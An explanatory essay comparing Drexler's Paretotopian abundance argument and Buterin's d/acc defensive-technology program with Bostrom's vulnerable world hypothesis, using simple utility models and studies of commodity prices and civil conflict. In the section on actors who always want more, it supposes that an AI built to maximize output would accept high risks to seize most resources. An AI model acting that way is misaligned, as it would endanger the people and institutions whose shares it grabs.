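# Abundance and Defensive Technology in Place of Bans: Paretotopian and d/acc Proposals and What They Still Prohibit

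## The proposals and the bans they hope to avoid

Paretotopian proposals and d/acc are plans for keeping a technologically powerful world safe while forbidding as little as possible. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, uses "Paretotopian" to describe reachable futures that almost everyone today would strongly prefer to the present. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, coined the name d/acc (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration) for a program to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power. Both men are responding to the fear that some future invention will let a few people, or one government, do harm that no society could absorb, and that only sweeping bans enforced by sweeping police powers could prevent it.

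### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out that fear most carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck. His main example is the atomic bomb. Building one turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, any inventive science student could have destroyed a city, and no government could have taken glass and metal out of circulation.

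Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop a determined individual or small group, and they have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to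 be at all confident that it is false.

He sorts the dangers by what drives them. In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about. It need not be very easy. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a germ that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. Such a technology is offense-dominant, meaning that attacking is cheaper and surer than protecting: the five need one release, while the defenders have to protect everybody. (Good encryption is defense-dominant, because locking a message costs almost nothing and breaking the lock is very hard.)

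In Type-2a, powerful actors have destructive abilities and a reason to use them. Suppose that during the Cold War missile submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. The superpower that struck first might have suffered fairly little damage, so each would have been afraid to wait. In Type-2b, many people each do a little damage, and the total is catastrophic. An example would be a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warmed it by 15 or 20 degrees. Type-0 is an accident in which everyone acts in good faith but the technology has a danger that nobody foresaw. Bostrom's example is the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons but got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

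Bostrom considers four general responses and sees little hope in two of them, restricting technology across the board and changing people's motives. A complete halt to invention would itself be a catastrophe. He estimates that even halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people a given weapon would require, and for some weapons one is enough. The two remaining responses are preventive policing and global governance.

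Bostrom's picture of preventive policing is deliberately extreme. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes suspicious footage to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world GDP. Global governance would deal with states. In the first-strike case, it would order all nuclear weapons dismantled and carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary to keep them dismantled. Some dangers call for both preventive policing and global governance, because someone could release the germ in even a single country that declined to watch its citizens.

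Each of these remedies relies on an enforcer, a human or AI body that can stop a forbidden act against the will of the person or state attempting it. The officer who sends police to a kitchen laboratory is an enforcer, but an air filter that keeps the germ out of the neighbors' lungs is not, because it protects them without stopping anyone.

Bostrom acknowledges that strong surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might end political progress for good. He does not say whether the remedies are worth having on balance, but he argues that waiting is risky, since the warning before a Type-1 danger could be as short as hours or days, and nobody can build a reliable surveillance system in that time. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and pointed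 to the downsides of relying too much on governance.

### Proposals for another way

Drexler was already sketching an alternative when Bostrom's paper came out. Drexler (2018) presented it in a talk at an effective altruism conference in London. He argued that AI would enormously expand what humanity can produce, that this would make fighting over shares a bad strategy, and that truly defensive military systems could offer an "exit door" from arms races. He stressed that he wanted many different policies that could coexist rather than a single pattern for the world, and he wanted them to be acceptable to the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor.

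Drexler (2024) reused the talk's title for his essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, which defines a Pareto-preferred outcome as one that leaves at least one party better off and no party worse off. If two countries share a river, a dam that gives the upstream country electricity without changing the downstream country's water is Pareto-preferred to having no dam. If the dam dries out the downstream fields, it is not Pareto-preferred, however large the total gain, and the downstream country has a reason to fight it. The standard for a Paretotopian outcome is looser, requiring only that *almost* everyone is better off than now and *almost* no one is worse off. The "almost" matters for bans because people who want ruin for its own sake, or whose position depends on others' weakness, fall outside the consensus, and the consensus alone does not protect anyone from them.

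The essay belongs to a series that Drexler has published in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, since June 2024. The series' pieces on military security run from mid-2024 to May 2025. In *About the Author*, Drexler traces his method to his earlier work on molecular engineering, which began with a 1981 paper and continued through a doctorate at MIT. He uses the same method in the proposals, reasoning from what physics and engineering would permit, so a reader who doubts the engineering will doubt much of the rest. In the 2018 talk, he complained that the technologies people find credible do not overlap at all with the ones he considers realistic.

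*Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, bases its approach on voluntary cooperation. Its premise is that people's values differ and will probably diverge further, so no grand plan can suit everyone. Parties who are free to refuse a deal will tend to accept only those that leave them better off, and will otherwise leave one another alone. A plan that makes one side much richer at the other's expense may raise total wealth, but the loser will resist it and may even strike first. The book cites Drexler's abundance argument as a reason to expect cooperation to become even more attractive.

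Buterin followed "My techno-optimism" (November 2023) with *d/acc: one year later* (2025), which calls for technologies that shift the balance toward defense without giving central authorities more power. He quotes the freedom tag passage as an example of what he hopes to avoid. He objects that central authorities are often a source of risk themselves, noting that governments funded research that may have caused the Covid pandemic and that the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. He also doubts that ordinary safety regulation would reach the most dangerous actors, which he takes to be militaries in the case of superintelligent AI, because governments tend to exempt their own militaries.

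Buterin and Bostrom agree more than this quarrel suggests. The word "differential" echoes a principle Bostrom first stated in 2002, to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Bostrom still recommends it, and his examples include disease monitoring and the detection of secret weapons programs. But he denies that it can be enough by itself where protection is much harder to develop than attack, or where destruction keeps the advantage "even at technological maturity". Much of the disagreement is about how many technologies are like that. Neither side can settle it by argument alone, because the balance between attack and protection is different for germs, software and missiles.

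### Three ways a ban becomes unnecessary

A ban is unnecessary when nobody would carry out the act successfully anyway. A simple formula separates the ways in which that can come about. Let G be what success would add to what the actor has without it, p the chance of success, and C the cost the actor expects to bear. An actor who weighs only these things will attempt the act when

p × G > C.

Suppose the gain G is 10, the chance of success p is one half and the cost C is 3. The expected gain is 5, which exceeds the cost, so the attempt goes ahead. Drexler's approach reduces the gain, since an extra share is hardly worth taking when everyone has plenty. If the gain falls to 5, the expected gain is only 2.5, less than the cost. Buterin relies mainly on defenses that lower the chance of success. If they cut it to one in five while the gain stays at 10, the expected gain is 2. A third approach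 is to raise the cost, for instance by making the actor pay for the damage. With the original gain and chance of success, a cost of 6 would exceed the expected gain. Changing the gain or the cost works only if the actor weighs one against the other, while a good enough defense also works against someone who does not.

That difference determines how much of Bostrom's list each route can address. Type-2a dangers arise from the incentives of a few states, so reducing the benefits of destructive acts and increasing their drawbacks can both help. Type-2b dangers are harder to address than they look. Bostrom guesses that saving less than 1 percent of annual income might tempt half the world's population into an act that is ruinous when that many people do it. Because the figure is a share of income, making everyone richer would not obviously reduce the temptation. Charging polluters for the damage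 would do more, but someone would have to collect the money, by force if a polluter refused.

Only defense is left for Type-1, because wealth and penalties do not dissuade a person who wants the destruction itself. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each made one attempt and defenses defeated 99 in every 100, about 80 attempts would still succeed. A society could live with that many burglaries, but not with that many city-destroying bombs. The formula does not cover Type-0 accidents, because nobody intends or foresees the harm.

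A proposal has to keep some bans where all three routes fall short. These remaining prohibitions cover acts that it would still forbid and stop by force, even with incentives and defenses in place. For example, clean indoor air and quick vaccines might end every natural outbreak but not one caused by a germ designed to get around them. A rule against making that germ, with someone empowered to halt the work, would be a remaining prohibition.

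### Why verification matters to all three

None of the routes works well unless the parties can check on one another. A state that attacks first gains, among other things, relief from the fear of being attacked, which Bostrom calls the main attraction of a nuclear first strike. It has less to gain in this way if it can see that its rival is not preparing an attack. Defenses can also cause alarm, because a neighbor may mistake an interceptor for an offensive weapon. Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, therefore pairs defensive systems with verification that lets each side tell the other's defensive forces from offensive ones. Lastly, nobody can penalize an attacker without knowing who carried out the attack.

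Checking of this kind could easily turn into the surveillance that the proposals are meant to avoid. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) argues that people can avoid both invasive monitoring and vulnerability. He proposes structured transparency, which reveals only the agreed facts to only the agreed parties. Its tools include redaction, limits on the number and kind of questions an inspector may put to a database, and AI that searches for specific threats without showing people all the data. Buterin looks to zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without disclosing the data behind it. Bostrom also discusses structured transparency, with a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system will run. He sees no fundamental barrier to it but leaves open how likely it is in practice.

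Verification also requires consent or pressure, because a state can refuse inspectors. If a state refused a mutual-security arrangement that it understood to be feasible, Drexler would see the refusal as a sign of possible hostile intent and expect the other side to arm in response.

### What Drexler and Buterin do not claim

Drexler and Buterin both accept that a rich or well-defended world may still need rules. Drexler concedes that abundance leaves the desire for power over others "problematic". He also writes that if nothing could stop an engineered pandemic once it began, advanced AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the organism, though he admits that this suggests dystopian prospects. Buterin turned to rules after critics argued that if superintelligence may be only years away, speeding up good technologies is not enough and someone must slow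 the bad ones. He supports legal liability and, if that proves too weak, a reserve power to cut the world's computing capacity for a year or two. He describes both as temporary stopgaps.

Buterin and Drexler differ on how much to rely on central authority. Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Drexler also worries about abuse of power, but he is more willing to work through great powers and their existing military establishments, which he expects to design and run the new defenses. He thinks "properly positioned" AI resources could thwart any threat, but that phrase leaves open who would position them.

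They also differ on how to get a reluctant state to cooperate. Drexler defends what he calls coercive cooperation, in which a government that sees the promise of mutual defense presses a rival to accept it. He would rather that government warn its rival where an arms race leads than threaten punishment, though he accepts that governments will have threats at hand, and he welcomes similar pressure from the rival. Buterin is warier of letting one power take the lead. He criticizes a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win a decisive advantage in AI and then force limits on China. If limits are necessary, Buterin would rather do the hard work of negotiating ones that bind everyone equally.

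## How abundance weakens the motive to seize

When parties divide a fixed stock of resources, anything one gains another loses. Drexler argues that the prospect of a very large increase in the stock changes their incentives, even though dividing the new total is still zero-sum. Half of an enormous total already gives a party most of what it could hope for, and fighting for more puts that half at risk. He does not think resources explain every war. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he traces war to tribes competing for land, and he expects the hostilities that grew out of that competition to persist even if the competition itself disappeared.

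### From a fixed total to a thousandfold increase

Suppose the total is 1 and parties A and B hold 0.5 each. If nothing grows, A can reach 0.9 only by pushing B down to 0.1. If the total rises to 1.5, both can gain, for example by taking 0.75 each, but either could still gain more by seizing most of the total. Taking 90 percent would give it 1.35 and leave the other with 0.15, less than a third of what it started with. An increase of 50 percent is already large by ordinary standards. The world economy would take about 12 years to grow that much at 3.5 percent a year, which Drexler gives as its usual rate.

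If the total rises to 1,000, a party with only 10 percent of it has 100 units, 200 times what it had before. Drexler said in his 2018 talk that someone could take a very large share and everyone would still be far ahead. He thought fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in light of such a future.

The argument also needs an assumption about how much people value additional resources, which economists call utility. If utility is linear, every additional unit is worth the same, whereas if it is logarithmic, every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler uses logarithmic utility because extra resources usually matter less to people who already have a lot. In natural logarithms, going from 0.5 to an equal share of 500 is worth 6.9, and going from 0.5 to 900 is worth 7.5. The additional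 400 units are 400 times what the two parties originally had together, but they raise the value of the gain by only about 9 percent.

Others will also resist a party that tries to seize those units, and if this leads to war, it could lose everything it stood to gain. Drexler concludes that even a selfish party does best by aiming for a division that the others consider reasonably fair.

Drexler adds that some wants can be fully satisfied. A family with a comfortable home gains little from a tenth one, so the benefit of having more falls off even faster than it would under logarithmic utility. Other goods are non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. If a country publishes the recipe for a new medicine, its neighbor doesn't need to conquer it to get the recipe. Drexler expects information goods and services of this kind to become more important, which would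 leave less to fight over.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, and its numbers are not Drexler's. Two parties hold 0.5 each, and the total is about to rise to T. One of them can accept half of the new total, or it can try for 90 percent. If the attempt fails, it goes back to 0.5. Let q be the chance of failure. With logarithmic utility, and measuring everything from the starting point of 0.5:

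- accepting half is worth ln(T)
- a successful attempt is worth ln(1.8 × T)
- a failed attempt is worth 0

The attempt is worthwhile when (1 − q) × ln(1.8 × T) is greater than ln(T). Rearranging gives the highest failure risk worth running:

q = ln(1.8) / ln(1.8 × T)

With linear utility, the same reasoning gives q = 0.4T / (0.9T − 0.5). The table also includes a party whose wants are quickly satisfied. Its utility is −1/x, where x is what it holds, so its utility approaches a ceiling as x grows.

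| New total | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility | Quickly satiable wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 59% | 47% |
| 10 | 47% | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 8% | 0.04% |

Without growth, a party that tries to seize a larger share of resources and fails is no worse off than if it had not tried, so any chance of success is worth taking. If resources will grow a thousandfold, a party with logarithmic utility should try to seize 90 percent of them only if it is at least 92 percent sure of succeeding.

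With logarithmic utility, abundance weakens the motive to seize by raising C, the cost of failure, in the inequality p × G > C. As the total grows from 1 to 1,000, the amount a party loses if it fails rises from nothing to 6.9. The gain G stays the same, because having 90 percent instead of 50 percent multiplies a party's holdings by 1.8 at either total, which is worth ln(1.8), or about 0.59. Abundance lowers G only for people whose wants are more easily satisfied than a logarithm implies.

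Drexler discusses this problem in a footnote. A doubling has equal value at any level of wealth in the logarithmic model, he notes, but most people with $100,000 a year would care far more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on a person's starting position. His argument therefore relies on how one very large gain looks from today, when even the smaller of the two fortunes would transform a person's life.

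The example also depends on the assumption that a party loses all the new wealth if its attempt fails. If failure instead only reduced its share of the new total from 50 percent to 40 percent, the highest risk of failure worth taking would be about 72 percent, with or without growth, because the loss would grow in proportion to the total. Abundance may deter a war that would wreck the new economy, but it does much less to deter a theft or a small land grab with a modest penalty.

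Abundance adds less deterrence where war is already ruinous. If failure would leave the party with a tenth of what it holds today, the highest risk of failure worth taking is 20 percent even without growth, and thousandfold growth lowers it to 6 percent.

### Actors who always want more

Some people and AIs might value resources linearly. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible may value the billionth life as much as the first. An AI built to produce as much of something as it can would have no reason to slow down after the first thousand units. For such an actor, the acceptable failure risk in the example never falls below about 44 percent, however large the total becomes. Making failure worse does not help much, because the actor would still accept a risk of up to 44 percent even if a failed attempt left it with nothing.

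One reply is that actors with different values can trade. Suppose two parties agree that one with linear utility gets 90 percent of the 1,000 units and one with logarithmic utility gets 10 percent. The first gets everything it would have tried to seize, without the risk. The second gets 100 units and about 77 percent of the utility gain it would have had from an equal split. Both are far better off than they are now.

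This works less well when both parties have linear utility, because giving up any share costs either of them a proportional amount of utility. They may still prefer a settlement because fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over, but that reason doesn't depend on abundance. The trade also gives more to the party with the larger appetite, so each party has a reason to pretend that it can never have enough.

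### Status and power over others

A government that wants its country to be the richest in the world gets no closer to that goal if everyone's wealth grows a thousandfold. Drexler answers that abundance need not disturb the existing order. In his 2018 talk, he imagined billionaires staying on top and building starships while the world's poorest people had "only" orbital spacecraft. This should reassure people who fear losing their position, but it offers little to those who want to overtake someone. Drexler claims only that a vast increase in wealth can soften the problem to some degree.

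The desire for power over others is harder to satisfy with goods. A ruler who wants obedience needs other people to give something up, and making them richer may even make them less obedient. Drexler has no economic answer to this. He suggests in the talk that people object to others' wealth and security because the wealthy and secure tend to use these advantages at everyone else's expense. His remedy is to make weaker parties safe alongside stronger ones, which he calls defensive stability. He considers it achievable even when resources are very unequal, but that is a claim about military technology, which the argument about utility does not support.

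### Growth that comes in small steps

The example treats the thousandfold increase as a single event, but growth usually comes gradually. This matters because logarithmic utility depends only on ratios. A thousandfold increase is roughly 17 successive increases of 50 percent, and a party that looked only one step ahead would accept a failure risk of up to 59 percent at each step. At 3.5 percent growth a year, the increase would take about 200 years, and the party would accept a risk of up to 94 percent in any one year. In both cases, the acceptable risk would stay well above the reassuring figure of 8 percent.

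Drexler acknowledges the difficulty, writing that a series of incremental decisions differs from a single decision about transformative change. His argument can still work if the wealth arrives gradually, but a party must foresee that wealth and believe that a war now would forfeit the later growth as well. Drexler expects AI to be visibly on the verge of explosive growth at some point, and he wants diplomats and researchers to have draft agreements ready before then.

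Even a government that foresees growth has more reason to seize if it is impatient. If it cares only about the period in which the total grows to 10, it will accept a 20 percent risk of failure instead of 8 percent. A leader who expects to lose office next year may care about even less of the growth, and one who doubts that the growth will come at all is close to the fixed-total case.

### Shifts in power and unreliable promises

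Even without abundance, war is puzzling if both sides are rational. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom quote Brito and Intriligator's observation that both sides would usually be better off if the expected loser paid the expected victor and nobody fought. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives a well-known account of why they fight anyway. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarizes his two main reasons. States have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have a motive to misrepresent, and they cannot always commit to keeping an agreement.

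A second example illustrates the commitment problem. Suppose state A would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war against state B today, but B is rising so quickly that A's chance will be only 20 percent next year. The winner takes everything, and a war destroys a tenth of what is at stake. If they fight now, A can expect 63 percent of the original total and B 27 percent. B could offer A a permanent share of 65 percent, which would leave both better off than a war. But next year A could expect only 18 percent from fighting, so B could cut A's share to 19 percent without provoking a war. A can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the offer and may attack while it is still stronger.

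Fearon described this kind of preventive war along with two other commitment problems. One arises when striking first brings an advantage, and the other when states bargain over something that will affect their future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Powell (2006) showed that the same basic mechanism underlies all three. The Czechoslovak case is especially relevant to Drexler's proposal because factories and energy supplies can also produce weapons, so a party that accepts 10 percent of the new wealth may later be too weak to keep it.

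Abundance can still discourage war if the declining state is confident of keeping a modest share. Suppose the total is about to rise to 1,000 and A has logarithmic utility. A war now would give A 900 units if it won and leave it with its present 0.5 if it lost. With a 0.7 chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.7 × ln(1,800), or about 5.2. Waiting and keeping 18 percent is worth ln(360), or about 5.9, so A would rather wait. If A expected its share to fall below about 9.5 percent, it would rather fight. The danger is greatest when the rising state may soon be able to take everything. The LessWrong essay describes a significant risk of pre-emptive war for this reason in the period before one state develops superintelligent AI.

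*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, an article in Political Violence at a Glance, explains a reply to Fearon's problem by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro. If everyone can fully observe military investments, and those investments take time to pay off, the threat of a preventive attack deters the rising state from making them. War then requires uncertainty about whether power is shifting. The article gives the example of Iran, which insists that its nuclear program is peaceful but would say the same if the program were meant to change the balance of power.

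This reply makes inspection at least as important as wealth to Drexler's case. It also has a drawback, because the peace that Debs and Monteiro describe depends on a believable threat to attack. It may apply poorly to AI if a software breakthrough can shift the balance of power faster than an inspector can notice it.

### Deals made under threat

A deal can leave both parties better off than a war would and still be a form of robbery. The payment that Brito and Intriligator describe is Pareto-preferred to fighting, but the side that pays would have been better off if its rival had left it alone. Whether an agreement is voluntary in any useful sense depends on what happens to a party that refuses it.

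The ultimatum game is a simple model of this problem. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A second player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, so the first player can keep almost everything.

Drexler answers greed by pointing to the risk of conflict it brings. That risk depends on how the victim responds, and abundance changes the victim's incentives too. Suppose A demands 90 percent of the new total. If the total is 1.5, giving in would take B from 0.5 down to 0.15, so B has good reason to resist. If the total is 1,000, giving in would still bring B 100 units. If successful resistance would win B half of the total and failure would leave it with 0.5, then with logarithmic utility B should resist only if its chance of success is above about 77 percent. Abundance makes a larger share less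 important to the aggressor, but it also makes giving in more attractive to the victim, so an aggressor who understands this will expect little resistance.

B can protect itself by becoming known for refusing unfair demands, which many people do refuse when they play the ultimatum game for real money. Abundance makes this strategy easier in one respect. In the worked example, a logarithmic aggressor facing a total of 1,000 will not accept a failure risk above 8 percent, so B would deter it by refusing and successfully resisting in one case out of ten. Against an aggressor with linear utility, B would have to do so in about 45 percent of cases. The difficulty is that A has to believe B would give up 100 units to refuse an unfair demand. B's refusal would be much more believable if it could defend its half without losing much, and it would then depend less on its reputation.

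### Evidence from coffee and oil

Nobody can test the argument directly, because no society has experienced a thousandfold increase in wealth within a few years. The closest evidence comes from smaller changes in wealth in places where armed groups could fight over it. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2008) studied about 900 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during the civil war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. They combined world commodity prices with data on what each municipality produced to test whether, when a commodity's price changed, violence changed more in the places that produced more of it.

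For coffee, higher prices meant less violence. When prices fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003, violence rose more in the average coffee-growing municipality than in places that grew no coffee. The additional increase was 4 percent for attacks by guerrillas, 7 percent for attacks by paramilitaries, 8 percent for clashes and 6 percent for casualties. Wages also fell, which suggests that armed groups could recruit workers more cheaply.

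Oil had the opposite effect. When its price rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005, paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 13 percent in the average oil-producing municipality and 27 percent in the average municipality that oil passed through on its way to market. (These percentages come from the 2008 draft; Dube and Vargas published the article in 2013.)

Armed groups took oil money in several ways. They drilled so many holes in Colombia's main pipeline that people called it the flute. The mayors of six oil municipalities gave one paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets. Elsewhere, paramilitaries forced officials to award public contracts to particular firms and then took 30 percent of the money from those firms. Carreri and Dube later found, in *Do Natural Resources Influence Who Comes to Power, and How?* (2017), that when oil prices rose, politicians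 with paramilitary ties won office more often in oil-producing municipalities and fewer candidates ran against them.

Dube and Vargas checked whether something peculiar to coffee or oil explained the pattern. They found the same negative relationship for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco, and the same positive one for coal and gold. They also found no sign that coffee growers had switched to coca, the source of cocaine, when coffee prices fell.

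Their explanation uses a model by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó in which people choose between honest work and stealing. There are L workers, of whom Lₛ are thieves, and together the thieves steal a share S of everyone's income. K is the amount of capital, r is the return on it and w is the wage. People move between the two occupations until both pay the same:

(S / Lₛ) × [rK + w(L − Lₛ)] = (1 − S) × w

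The left side is the loot per thief, and the right side is what an honest worker keeps. A higher coffee price raises wages relative to the return on capital and draws people out of theft, because coffee takes a lot of labor to grow. A higher oil price does the reverse, because producing oil takes a lot of equipment and few workers.

The equation poses a problem for Drexler's argument. If wages and returns to capital both rise a thousandfold, so do both sides of the equation, and the number of thieves stays the same. Logarithmic utility does not change this, because the model has no risk of death or punishment and a worker picks whichever occupation pays more. Abundance would reduce theft if thieves stood to lose their comfortable lives, as in the worked example, but in the model theft falls only when honest work pays better relative to the available loot.

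### Evidence across countries

Colombia might be unusual, and other researchers had reached conflicting results, so Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) combined 46 natural experiments in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* These were studies of price changes that the producing areas had not caused. In the 2020 working paper, they searched 3,346 records and found 376 relevant studies, of which 46 met their standards. They could put 88 estimates from 37 of the 46 on a common scale. Each figure below is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, that follows a typical (one standard deviation) rise in price. The p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least that large by chance if there were none.

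| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average across the studies | Average if true effects differ between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 45 | −0.021 (p < 0.001) | −0.009 (p = 0.165) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 (p = 0.001) | +0.010 (p = 0.001) |
| Small-scale (artisanal) mining | 16 | +0.004 (p = 0.027) | +0.004 (p = 0.071) |
| Commercial mining | 4 | 0.000 (p = 0.896) | +0.003 (p = 0.402) |
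| Several types together | 10 | +0.004 (p = 0.592) | +0.006 (p = 0.726) |
| Overall | 88 | −0.001 (p = 0.619) | +0.004 (p = 0.223) |

Higher prices had no overall effect on the level of conflict, because the effects of different commodities canceled out. The results are most consistent for oil and vary more for agriculture, perhaps because some farming uses little labor. In one of the studies, higher banana prices worsened conflict only where large plantations grew the fruit.

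The numbers look tiny partly because of the scale. In an earlier draft, Blair and colleagues applied their agricultural estimate to Peru and Colombia, where coffee prices rose by 190 percent between 1993 and 1998. The estimate implied 55 percent fewer attacks in the coffee-growing areas.

The meta-analysis left open whether farm prices affect the outbreak of full civil wars, because the one study of that question had found little evidence that they do. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalyzed that study's data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. The original price index let each crop's weight change as a country's exports changed, so it mixed changes in price with changes in quantity. When Ciccone held the weights constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices reduced the likelihood of a civil war starting by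 about 30 percent.

All of these studies cover civil conflict, mostly in countries much poorer than average, and effects that appear within a few years. They provide little evidence about how two great powers would behave on the verge of a thousandfold increase in wealth, but they are evidence against the simple idea that more wealth means less fighting.

### Wealth that can be looted

The amount of conflict that wealth causes seems to depend partly on how easily someone can take it. Gold and diamonds from small-scale mines are easy to carry and hard to guard, and higher prices for them led to somewhat more conflict, even though the mines employ many people. Higher prices had no clear effect for commercial mines, which rebels would struggle to operate. Blair and colleagues suggest that wealth may have to be lootable for higher prices to cause fighting, but they are wary of concluding much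 from four estimates.

Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei's *Oil price shocks and conflict escalation* (2022) provides better evidence by comparing countries with onshore oil to countries with offshore oil. Both kinds of oil require a lot of capital, but rebels can get at onshore oil more easily, according to a VoxEU article of the same title. Using data on 132 countries from 1962 to 2009, the economists found that oil windfalls escalated conflict where the oil was onshore and de-escalated it where the oil was offshore.

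The abundance Drexler foresees would come from automation, so it would probably resemble oil more than coffee. If machines do most of the work, higher output would not necessarily give people wages that they would lose by joining an armed group. They would need some other income that depends on peace, such as a public payment or a share in the machines. A few large automated plants that any armed group could capture would also be a tempting prize, especially as their output grew. Many smaller plants that stop working when seized would be less tempting, and a design that anyone may copy would hardly be worth seizing.

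Protecting wealth can also strengthen whoever protects it. Andersen and colleagues argue that offshore oil reduces conflict because the government receives the income safely and can spend it on its capacity to fight. This may be good for a country with a decent government, but it also makes a bad government harder for its people to resist.

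## How stronger defenses reduce the need for an enforcer

Buterin wants protection that does not also strengthen whoever provides it. If most attacks fail, nobody has to find and stop attackers in advance, so a society can get by with a weaker enforcer.

### The four domains of d/acc

In a 2024 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin divided defense into the world of atoms and the world of bits. The world of atoms includes physical defense, which deals with large objects such as tanks, and biological defense, which deals with small ones such as viruses. In the world of bits, he separated cyberdefense from information defense by asking whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree about someone who breaks into a bank's computers, but they often disagree about misinformation. As an example, Buterin noted that some Bitcoin enthusiasts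 would call him a scammer.

| Domain | Example of a threat | Defenses Buterin favors |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Loss of food and power in a war | Local solar power and food production, satellite internet |
| Biological | An airborne pandemic | Air filters, early detection, vaccines that ordinary medical facilities can make |
| Cyber | Computer break-ins | Encryption, software with mathematically proven properties |
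| Information | Scams and false claims | Fact-checks that people with opposing politics both rate as helpful, prediction markets |

Buterin is wary of developing weapons, even for defense, because a person who develops them to help Ukraine has no say over who will use them in the next war. He prefers technologies that help people survive, and he claims that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, not from blast and radiation.

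Many of these technologies are also useful in peacetime. Solar panels and batteries lower energy bills and keep a village powered when the grid fails. In *d/acc*, Buterin writes that the tools that help people survive tend to be closely related to the ones that help them thrive.

### Why easy defense might favor freedom

In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that democratic and decentralized societies do best where defense is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. The reasoning is that people who can't hold off raiders need a protector, who can demand taxes and obedience because leaving would mean facing the raiders alone. Stronger defenses let people refuse these demands by making the protector unnecessary.

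His main example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped keep it independent while Nazi Germany and its allies surrounded it. He also mentions Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where many people historically lived beyond the reach of any state. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he cited the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts sea powers with land powers. He said an island can safely be open to trade and foreigners, while people on the Mongolian steppe learned that they had to conquer or be conquered.

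Buterin picked these examples knowing how they turned out, so they illustrate the claim more than they test it. Britain is an awkward example because, although the sea protected its liberties at home, its navy conquered much of the world. A country that is safe from attack may have more to spend on attacking others. Defenses can also become obsolete. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the interview, gives the example of the Mohists in ancient China, who helped cities build better walls until siege weapons improved enough to overcome them.

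### What goes wrong when one part is missing

Buterin explains the three parts of his program by imagining what would happen without each one. Without the defensive part, people build powerful technologies and spread them widely without asking whether those technologies favor attack. This may stop any one group from taking over at first. But if attacking is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge permanently.

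If defenses are not decentralized, safety depends on a central authority that may itself be dangerous. Buterin objects to the extreme case, universal surveillance, and to a milder one in which biotechnology companies keep their methods secret and resist public scrutiny of food and vaccines.

Without "acceleration", society tries to stay safe by holding technology back. Buterin thinks this gives up enormous benefits and is unstable, because whoever cheats most successfully will get ahead. He acknowledges that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far but does not think such strategies can work forever.

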